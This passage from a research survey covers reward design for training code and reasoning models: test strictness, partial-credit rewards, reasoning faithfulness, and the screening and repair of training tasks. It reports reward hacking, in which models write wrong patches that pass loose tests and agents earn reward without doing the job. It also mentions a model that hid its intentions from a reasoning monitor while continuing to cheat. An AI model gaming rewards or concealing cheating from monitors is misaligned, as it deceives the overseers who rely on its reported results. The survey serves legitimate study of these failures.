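| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 57.3 | 59.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Not reported | 65.3–66.2 | 67.8 |

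The new tests gave the best score each time, by 1.6 to 2.6 points. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of about three points, but their headline score of 68.4 also includes partial credit, which the comparison runs didn't have.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, found the same pattern with a smaller model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to write code, using rewards from tests that other models generated. The coding model performed best when the tests came from their own generator. That generator predicted the correct output for its tests 74% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier generator, so its tests were again more accurate as well as better at finding bugs.

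### How strong is the evidence for better tests?

In all of these studies, researchers tested methods they had developed themselves, and each training result appears to come from a single run. He et al. tested on only 105 problems. Their model trained with the new tests beat the untrained one by about one problem on pass@1, though by nine on pass@10. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the model on its own programs. A copy trained only on incorrect programs scored 34.0, while one trained on a random mixture of correct and incorrect programs scored 32.8. There is little reason to expect incorrect programs alone to produce the better model, so differences of about a point on this test can probably arise by chance.

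Another weakness of the comparison by Fu and colleagues is that the two models may have trained on different problems as well as different tests. The researchers filtered the training problems separately for each set of tests, removing those that the model never solved, and kept 3,000 for each version.

Zhang and colleagues also tried their own version of He and colleagues' method. It scored 65.3, slightly below the 65.8 they got by simply asking a language model to write tests. This suggests that the method's benefit depends on the details of the setup, but it doesn't refute the original result, because the model and problems were different.

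Even with these weaknesses, the agreement between the studies is moderate evidence that better tests help on competition problems. Difficulty is the most likely reason for the contrast with MBPP. Of the rewarded MBPP programs, 15% failed the extra tests, and 47.6% of those were really wrong, so about 7% of rewards went to wrong code. In He and colleagues' evaluation, 39% of the programs that passed TACO's tests were wrong, and 82% on the hardest problems. A stronger model than the 7B one would write fewer wrong programs, but weak tests clearly leave more wrong rewards to correct on hard problems.

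Fu and colleagues' results by difficulty fit this account. Their tests raised the score by 0.1 points on easy problems, 2.6 on medium ones and 1.5 on hard ones. The earlier formula for random errors also predicts that false positives do the most damage when real successes are rare.

But the competition studies used larger models than the MBPP experiment as well as harder problems, and at least one trained for much longer. Fu and colleagues ran 65 updates, with 16 rollouts on each of 128 problems per update. That is about 133,000 rollouts, roughly 20 times as many as in an MBPP run. None of these studies varied difficulty while keeping the model and the amount of training fixed.

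A stricter test can help much more if it closes a loophole the policy is exploiting, as renaming the trains did in the earlier logic task.

### When a stricter check rejects correct answers

Each added test could wrongly reject a correct program. Suppose each test independently has a 1% chance of being faulty in a way that fails correct programs. A correct program would pass all the tests 97% of the time if there were 3 of them, but only 35% of the time if there were 105. Real faults tend to cluster in certain problems, so most problems would be affected less than this, but some could become impossible to pass.

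Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in training. They used a program to check whether the problem allowed each generated test input, and it rejected about 30% of them. When they skipped this check, the score with all-or-nothing rewards fell from 67.8 to 66.0. Training with the original tests gave 65.4, so leaving in the invalid tests removed about three quarters of the benefit of the generated tests. Even with the check, about 10% of the tests they kept were invalid.

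Asking a language model to repair weak tests can also produce tests that reject correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of software tasks in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Answer checkers in maths are often too strict already. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. The problem is worse outside maths, with rule-based checkers recognising only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

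TinyV is a small model that loosens a rule-based check by rechecking the answers it rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected responses examined in the TinyV study were correct. That figure is a share of rejected responses, not of correct answers. If a checker rejected half of all responses and never accepted a wrong one, the same figure would mean that it rejected about 28% of correct answers. Correcting these errors during training raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5, a gain similar to those from better tests on competition problems.

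Regrading rejected answers with an ordinary 1.5B judge brought a similar gain in the earlier experiment. Both results support loosening a check that penalises formatting, as long as the policy can't exploit the looser judge.

### All-or-nothing rewards or partial credit

Even accurate tests can be too strict for learning if the policy almost never passes all of them. If more thorough tests lower the pass rate from 10% to 2%, the share of mixed groups of eight falls from 57% to 15%. One remedy is partial credit, such as a reward equal to the share of tests passed, but this is less faithful to the instructions, which ask for a program that works on every valid input.

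In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards on 3,521 training problems. Each run had 768 updates, with 16 rollouts on each of 64 problems per update. They used both GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows averages over 403 test problems, where a program counts as correct only if it passes every test.

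| Model and algorithm | pass@1, all-or-nothing | pass@1, partial credit | pass@16, all-or-nothing | pass@16, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit made little difference to pass@1 except with Qwen3-4B, where it lowered the score by 2.2 points. It also lowered pass@16 by about two points in every comparison. Two points is only about eight problems, and all four comparisons used the same test set, so this suggests harm but isn't firm evidence of it. There is stronger evidence that partial credit didn't improve results, even though its extra signal seemed likely to help.

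Partial credit sped up early learning for the DeepSeek model under GRPO, but the all-or-nothing version caught up. By the end, 97% of the training problems were ones that both versions could solve or neither could. Li and colleagues also tried giving harder tests more weight, and using partial credit only for the first third of training. Neither clearly beat the all-or-nothing reward.

### Why partial credit can point the wrong way

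A program can pass many tests without being close to a correct solution. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the task is to compute, for each number in a grid, the product of all the other numbers, modulo a given number. One program multiplied everything into an enormous number and then divided, and it passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another was closer to a workable approach but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. Partial credit gave the first program a higher reward, even though the second was a better starting point.

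GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make this worse. Suppose one program in a group of eight passes 84% of the tests and the other seven each pass 20%. The first program gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct program would get under an all-or-nothing reward. For this group, an all-or-nothing reward would give all eight programs zero advantage, because none of them passes every test.

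Li and colleagues examined 392 problems where no rollout was fully correct. For each, they took a correct program from DeepSeek-R1, made one small update to the model using partial credit, and measured whether the model became more likely to produce that program. On average, the program's probability barely changed. It rose noticeably more when they added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group of rollouts.

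DeepSeek-R1 also separated programs that needed only small repairs from those with the wrong approach. On 57% of the problems, partial credit encouraged at least one program with the wrong approach and discouraged at least one that was nearly right. These opposing updates help explain why the average effect was close to zero.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Li and colleagues tracked only one correct program per problem, written by a different model, so they could have missed an update making other correct programs more likely. They also measured only a single update, while partial credit might help through a series of small improvements.

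### Smaller rewards for partial success

The form of partial credit matters too. Zhang and colleagues gave a reward of 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and 0.1 times the fraction of tests passed for anything in between. On LiveCodeBench, this raised the score from 65.4 to 66.3 with the original tests, from 67.8 to 68.4 with their new tests, and from 66.0 to 67.2 with the new tests but no validity check. These gains are small and appear to come from single runs, but the largest was in the version with the most faulty tests.

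The smaller reward prevents partial successes from competing with full ones. Take a group with one correct program, one that passes 84% of the tests and six that pass 20%. These are the resulting advantages:

| Program | All-or-nothing | Share of tests passed | Small partial reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | +2.65 | +1.97 | +2.64 |
| Passes 84% | −0.38 | +1.46 | −0.22 |
| Passes 20% | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.40 |

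If the reward is the share of tests passed, the update strongly encourages a program that doesn't work. With the small partial reward, the update discourages that program, though less than it discourages worse ones. But if no program in the group is fully correct, dividing by the standard deviation makes the partial differences large again. The problem that Li and colleagues found therefore remains, but only in groups where an all-or-nothing reward would provide no training signal.

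Partial credit also makes sense when faulty tests reject correct programs. If one of 40 tests is wrong, a correct program that passes the other 39 can still score higher than programs with real errors. An all-or-nothing reward would give them all the same failing score.

Partial credit may help more on tasks that the policy never solves at first. The earlier *RL Grokking Recipe* study found it useful as a warm-up on synthetic coding tasks of this kind. Li and colleagues tried a similar schedule on ordinary programming problems and found no clear gain. Some rollouts on those problems were already fully correct, so the all-or-nothing reward provided a learning signal from the start.

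### Does a correct answer mean the reasoning mattered?

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to careful reasoning, a lucky guess and an explanation that had no influence on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether RLVR nevertheless leads models to rely on their written reasoning. They used two measures:

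- **Causal importance:** the researchers cut off the reasoning at each point and measured how likely the model already was to give its final answer. If the answer was just as likely near the start as at the end, the rest of the reasoning had little effect.
- **Sufficiency:** GPT-4o-mini read the reasoning with the answer removed, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counted as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times.

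The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only the answer. Accuracy generally improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On a task about rearranging a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague restatement of the instructions.

The reasoning on some tasks may have been unnecessary. Yu and colleagues trained other copies to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, these copies did about as well as those that reasoned first, and on average slightly better. On the remaining tasks, the copies that reasoned first were about 18 points more accurate. An answer-only reward therefore seems to preserve useful reasoning mainly where the model needs it to succeed.

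### Rewarding the reasoning directly

Yu and colleagues then rewarded models for either causal importance or sufficiency, in addition to correct answers. Each added reward raised its own measure and generally raised the other one too, while accuracy stayed about the same. Models could have raised their sufficiency scores by copying the question into their reasoning, but the improvement remained when the researchers removed restatements of the question and measured again.

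This is evidence that a trainer can ask for more informative reasoning without losing accuracy, at least on these puzzles. It isn't evidence of better generalisation, because the extra demands didn't make the models more accurate. Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is correct, so reasoning that leads clearly to a wrong answer can count as fully sufficient, and a mistaken step can have a large causal effect.

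A small set of examples had a larger effect on accuracy. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks with very low scores on both measures and trained the model to imitate o3-mini's worked explanations before RLVR. Without these examples, accuracy levelled off at about 30%. With more of them, it reached roughly 50% to 63%, and both measures of reasoning also rose. The examples taught the model methods for solving the tasks, which a reward for clear reasoning can't teach if the model never finds them.

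Checking each step for correctness would be more direct, but the available judges are easy to mislead. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained with a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, so part of the gain had come from wording rather than logic. In another study they cover, a 1.5B model trained with such a judge fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K.

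Penalising a model for what it admits in its reasoning carries a different risk. The model may avoid the penalty by hiding its intentions while it continues to cheat, as one did in an earlier study that Khalifa and colleagues describe. This stricter reward could therefore make the model's behaviour harder to monitor.

### Which kinds of strictness are worth having?

Moderate evidence suggests that more thorough tests are worth having for hard programming problems, where weak tests accept many wrong programs, provided that someone also checks the new tests against correct solutions. Stronger evidence shows that, for short problems and small models, thorough tests make the training reward more accurate but improve the model little, if at all.

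All-or-nothing rewards are the safer default for code when the policy sometimes succeeds. A small partial reward is reasonable when full successes are very rare or the tests contain known errors, but its benefits are less certain.

For short maths and science answers, it is often better to accept more forms of the correct answer than to make the reward stricter. Requirements on the model's reasoning are useful if a developer wants people to be able to follow and check it, but there is little evidence so far that they make answers more accurate.

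## How are training tasks screened and repaired in practice?

Developers usually run a task's verifier first, then compare its tests with the task's instructions, measure how often a model passes, and try to pass the tests without doing the task. They also keep auditing tasks during training. Recent technical reports describe these steps in detail, but few give the number of tasks each step removes, and very few compare training with and without a given step.

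### What buyers complain about

The people Barber and Denain interviewed named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task. One startup founder said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision. Simulated websites were another common complaint, and a researcher at an AI lab said that many are careless AI-written copies too buggy to use for training. A basic copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000.

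*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) audited synthetic web environments and found that 12.4% of tasks in unrepaired environments were impossible, even though the internal check had marked them as feasible. Automatic repair reduced that share to 2.3%.

Task quality is hard to maintain at scale because it depends on supervision. Several interviewees said that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work, which includes making sure contractors don't hand the job to a language model. One founder said that the difficulty of making more tasks at the required standard limited the company's revenue. These opinions show what people in the business worry about, but they don't measure how many tasks are bad.

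### Execution checks

The first check is the standard one described earlier, which requires the verifier to return 0 on the starting state and 1 on the reference solution. *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) applies it to tasks for an agent that operates desktop software.

The first condition catches tasks that are complete at the start and verifiers that accept anything. The second catches broken environments and verifiers that reject the intended solution.

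Repeating the check exposes unstable tests. For command-line tasks, the company Reflection runs the reference solution and a do-nothing script five times each (Reflection Team, 2026, *Beam Model Technical Report*). Xiaomi requires its coding tasks to give the same results in eight reruns (LLM-Core team, 2026, *MiMo-V2.6*). A test that fails at random 10% of the time has a 90% chance of passing one run, a 59% chance of passing all five and a 43% chance of passing all eight.

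Even published datasets contain tasks that fail this check. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran it on 21,099 software tasks from three public training sets and rejected 15.3%. In about half of the rejected tasks, the reference repair didn't pass the task's own tests.

The check can't detect a mistake that the reference solution and the verifier share. Suppose the task is to sort a list of expenses by date and add a total, but the reference solution doesn't sort the list and the verifier doesn't check the order. The task passes the check, and an agent that adds the total without sorting earns full reward. The check also misses a verifier that accepts the total only in a particular cell that the instruction doesn't specify, as long as the reference happens to use that cell.

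### Checking the tests in both directions

To find these faults, developers need solutions other than the reference. The Tencent team alters a successful result so that it looks plausible but is wrong, which the verifier should reject. It also constructs a different valid result, which the verifier should accept. An agent then repairs tasks that fail, and every repaired task must pass the execution check and both tests again.

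The Reflection Team uses separate AI judges to check for two kinds of test error. An ambiguity judge looks for reasonable solutions that the tests would reject, and writes and runs one where practical. A verifier-strength judge lists the requirements before seeing the tests, then tries to pass them with incomplete work. Before either judge runs, a stricter review uses three model calls to answer each of three questions about the task, and a single negative answer rejects it. If each call wrongly rejected a sound task 5% of the time, independently of the others, the nine calls would reject 37% of sound tasks. In practice the calls probably make mistakes on the same tasks, so they would reject fewer sound tasks than this.

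Neither team reports rejection rates for these checks or compares training with and without them. Reflection does report that one later filter for office-work tasks kept only about 42% of them. That filter used a model from a different family than the one that wrote the tasks.

Liu and colleagues give much fuller figures. Their judge, built on Qwen3.8-27B, writes wrong patches that look plausible and correct patches that differ from the reference, then runs them through the scorer used in training. The judge may also find that the instruction is at fault. These are its verdicts on the 17,861 tasks that passed the execution checks:

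| Verdict | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 6,267 | 35.1% |
| Accepted after rewriting the instruction | 1,233 | 6.9% |
| Tests too loose | 5,351 | 30.0% |
| Tests too strict | 3,143 | 17.6% |
| Tests check something else | 885 | 5.0% |
| Reference doesn't properly fix the problem | 926 | 5.2% |
| Other | 56 | 0.3% |

One instruction was to rename a class from `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`. The judge left the class unchanged and added a line making the new name an alias for it. All 20 tests passed.

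The judge checks the tests before deciding whether to rewrite the instruction. If it started with the instruction, it could "repair" a task with an unreasonable test by adding the test's unreasonable requirement to the instruction.

### Does this screening improve training?

Liu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on the 7,500 accepted tasks and another on 7,500 tasks that had passed only the execution checks. The model trained on accepted tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five points where they compared the two.

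That comparison probably exaggerates how much a developer would gain from filtering an ordinary pool, because the judge had rejected about 91% of the tasks in the "unfiltered" set, compared with 58% of the whole pool. The experiment still shows that training on accepted tasks improves a model more than training on rejected ones.

The final models' scores are another reason to be cautious about the benefit of screening. Training a 4B model on unscreened tasks from one dataset, R2E-Gym, raised its score from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 25.0% to 38.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. The version trained on the screened tasks scored 65.0% on Verified but the same 38.3% on Pro. The two runs also differed in other settings, and the researchers used Verified to choose which checkpoint to report.

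Their test of repair was better controlled. They strengthened the tests for 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks with loose tests, checking that the reference solution still passed. They then trained two models on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stronger tests. The model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1% on Verified at step 200, while the other never exceeded 55.5% through step 350. The model with the stronger tests also mastered fewer of its training tasks by step 250 (29.0% compared with 40.9%), because wrong solutions no longer counted as correct.

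The gap is larger than the roughly two-point difference between repeated runs of the same recipe, but most of the paper's comparisons rest on single runs. All of these tasks had tests known to be loose, so strengthening the tests in a typical pool of tasks would help less. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that stricter tests improve an agent on long software tasks.

### Screening by pass rate

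Developers next look for tasks that a model sometimes passes. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One founder would accept a pass rate of zero only if another person had solved the task without seeing the answer.

The Reflection Team discards command-line tasks that a strong model fails to solve in a fixed number of attempts. For web-search tasks, it keeps a question if a stronger model's success rate is at least 12.5 percentage points higher than a weaker model's, or if the weaker model never succeeds. If the weaker model does better, the answer key may be wrong. Filtering for quality and difficulty cut several million candidate tasks to nearly one million. The Reflection Team doesn't report what share each filter removed.

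Liu and colleagues instead removed tasks during training. In the first 127 updates on R2E-Gym, 35.0% of rollouts were in groups of eight where every rollout failed, and 16.6% were in groups where every rollout passed. The trainer retired a task after one group with eight passes or three consecutive groups with none, so it didn't drop a failing task based on a single small sample. In one run, the share of rollouts in all-pass or all-fail groups fell from 49.4% to 19.6%. Retiring the repeatedly failed tasks saved computing but made no clear difference to accuracy, which averaged 53.2% when they were retired and 53.9% when they were kept.

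Retiring mastered tasks can also hide forgetting. In a longer run on the screened tasks, the 4B model's average reward on tasks it had already mastered fell from about 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. The training curve barely moved because retired tasks still counted as solved. A 9B model showed almost no such loss. Periodically retesting a sample of retired tasks would detect this forgetting.

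### Trying to cheat

The Reflection Team gives an AI agent a list of known ways to cheat, asks it to earn full reward without doing the job, and discards every command-line task on which the agent succeeds. The Xiaomi team cleaned up its environments after each attack and attacked them again until its agent could no longer cheat in any of them. The later rounds repeatedly exposed weaknesses that the earlier ones had missed.

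The number of tasks found exploitable depends on the model used to attack them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude models to write wrong patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 exploited 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 exploited an average of 57.8% over three runs. Both models received the first 30 lines of the reference patch, which a policy in training would not have. Without those lines, the newer model exploited 32.0%.

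A patch counted as wrong if it behaved differently from the reference on any input, so the count may include acceptable alternatives. The rates for the two attackers fall to 8.2% and 21.8% when only differences on inputs mentioned in the task description are counted.

These figures replace earlier ones that Gupta and Joshi quote, which were 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks and at least 25% of R2E-Gym tasks. Rajan later found that three of the SWE-bench tasks had accepted only patches equivalent to the correct one. The current R2E-Gym count is between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks.

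An exploitable task doesn't always lead to a wrong reward. Rajan also examined successful attempts that developers had collected as training examples. AI reviewers judged 6.9% of 873 patches from one dataset and 5.4% of 485 patches from R2E-Gym to be wrong. These rates could be higher for a policy under training.

### Repairs need checking too

Rajan used an automatic loop to write new tests for eight exploitable tasks, and when he ran them, the tests blocked every known incorrect patch in only two of the tasks. The first version of his paper had reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired for $3.60 in model fees, but that count relied on an AI judge's opinion of the tests, and three of the 11 tasks turned out not to be exploitable. A programming error had also made the loop write most of its tests against the wrong patches, so the two-of-eight result partly reflects that error. In a run without the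 error, the AI judge rated seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

The 61.9% defect rate mentioned earlier for machine-written repair tests also comes from this loop. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference patch, 65 failed. The causes included wrong import paths and a test that checked for the opposite of the documented behaviour.

A repair is reliable only if running the code confirms that the correct patch passes the new test and the wrong patch fails it. Using this rule, Rajan later produced tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training dataset. Each test makes the verifier reject one known mistake, but other mistakes may still pass.

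In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) repeat the attack on the verifier after each repair. They accept a repair only if previously collected honest solutions still pass and a new agent can still solve the task. On 102 command-line tasks, this process reduced the share of attempts in which Claude Opus 5 cheated successfully from 69.9% to 12.1%, while its honest success rate fell only from 93.1% to 91.2%. When the model could read the verifier's code, it still cheated successfully in 63.1% of attempts.

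In a simpler version with one repair per task, the checks on honest solutions raised honest success from 83.0% to 93.8%. The study measures attacks on finished verifiers and doesn't test whether the repairs improve training.

Automatic auditing is cheap compared with buying tasks. Rajan's probes of one training dataset cost $45.88 in model fees for 876 patches, or about five cents each, not counting the computing to run the code. Repair by engineers costs more. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Afterward, an AI attacker still found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

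### Audits of rollouts

Attempts at a task reveal faults that its designer didn't think to test for. Before training, the Xiaomi team has a coding agent try each software task four times. A second agent works out what a correct solution requires, judges all four attempts and compares its verdicts with the rewards. If it judges a rewarded solution to be wrong, that suggests the tests are too loose. A failed solution that it considers correct suggests that the tests are too strict or the environment is broken.

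Audits continue during training because the policy may find shortcuts that the attacking agent missed. An AI grader gives zero reward to confirmed cheating, and people use new cases to fix the environments. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training for both MiMo-V2.6 models, but that figure excludes any cheating the grader didn't detect.

Training the larger model cost $2.6 million, of which grading took 12.7%, or about $330,000. The grader also ranks correct solutions by quality, so only part of the $330,000 went to auditing.

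The Xiaomi team compared training on coding tasks with and without this grader. Without it, responses quickly grew longer and the pass rate stopped improving, whereas the pass rate with the grader was still rising at step 52. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the audits, because the grader also directed more of the learning signal towards better solutions.

When every attempt in a group fails, the Reflection Team also has AI judges decide whether the task is hard, unclear or broken. It doesn't report how training would have gone without these audits.

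### One pool of 1,000 tasks, in two orders

A worked example shows how the steps combine. The rates are illustrative, although the mix of faults roughly follows Liu and colleagues' results. Suppose a pool contains:

- 150 tasks that don't run or whose reference solution fails
- 200 tasks with tests so strict that the policy never passes
- 250 tasks with loose tests, which the policy passes 40% of the time, often with wrong solutions
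- 400 sound tasks, of which the policy always solves 100, solves 200 half the time and solves 100 only 5% of the time

The developer screens them as follows:

1. Execution checks remove the 150 tasks that don't work.
2. Checks in both directions flag 80% of the remaining faulty tasks and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. Repair succeeds on half of the faulty tasks flagged, and the developer discards everything else that was flagged.
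3. The policy attempts each task eight times. The developer drops tasks that it always passes and gives tasks with no passes 56 more attempts, keeping those with at least one success.
4. An attacking agent finds 60% of the remaining tasks with loose tests, and the developer discards them.

If the repaired tasks are as difficult on average as the sound ones, these are the results:

| Stage | Sound | Too loose | Too strict | Don't work | Total |
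|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 | 250 | 200 | 150 | 1,000 |
| After execution checks | 400 | 250 | 200 | 0 | 850 |
| After checks in both directions and repair | 540 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 630 |
| After pass-rate screening | 399 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 449 |
| After the attacking agent | 399 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 419 |

Suppose the developer instead starts with pass rates and discards every task with zero or eight passes in eight attempts. This leaves 478 tasks, 246 of which have loose tests. The filter raises the share of exploitable tasks from 25% to 51%, because wrong solutions sometimes pass loose tests and make those tasks look moderately difficult. It also discards 66 of the 100 hard but sound tasks and all 200 strict ones, 80 of which could have been repaired. Applying the other steps afterwards, and measuring the repaired tasks again, would leave about 280 sound tasks instead of 399.

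Extra attempts could recover the hard tasks, but they take many more rollouts before the execution checks and repairs than after. In the unscreened pool, 421 tasks have no passes in eight attempts, and only 16% of those are sound. Giving each of the 421 tasks 56 more attempts takes about 23,600 rollouts. After the checks and repairs, 131 tasks have no passes and 69% of them are sound, so the same number of extra attempts per task takes about 7,300 rollouts.

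The slower order wastes some judging and repair work on tasks that turn out to be too easy. After the execution checks, a developer could save that work by immediately dropping any task the policy always passes. But in a real pool, some of those tasks would look easy only because their tests are loose, and repair might have made them useful.
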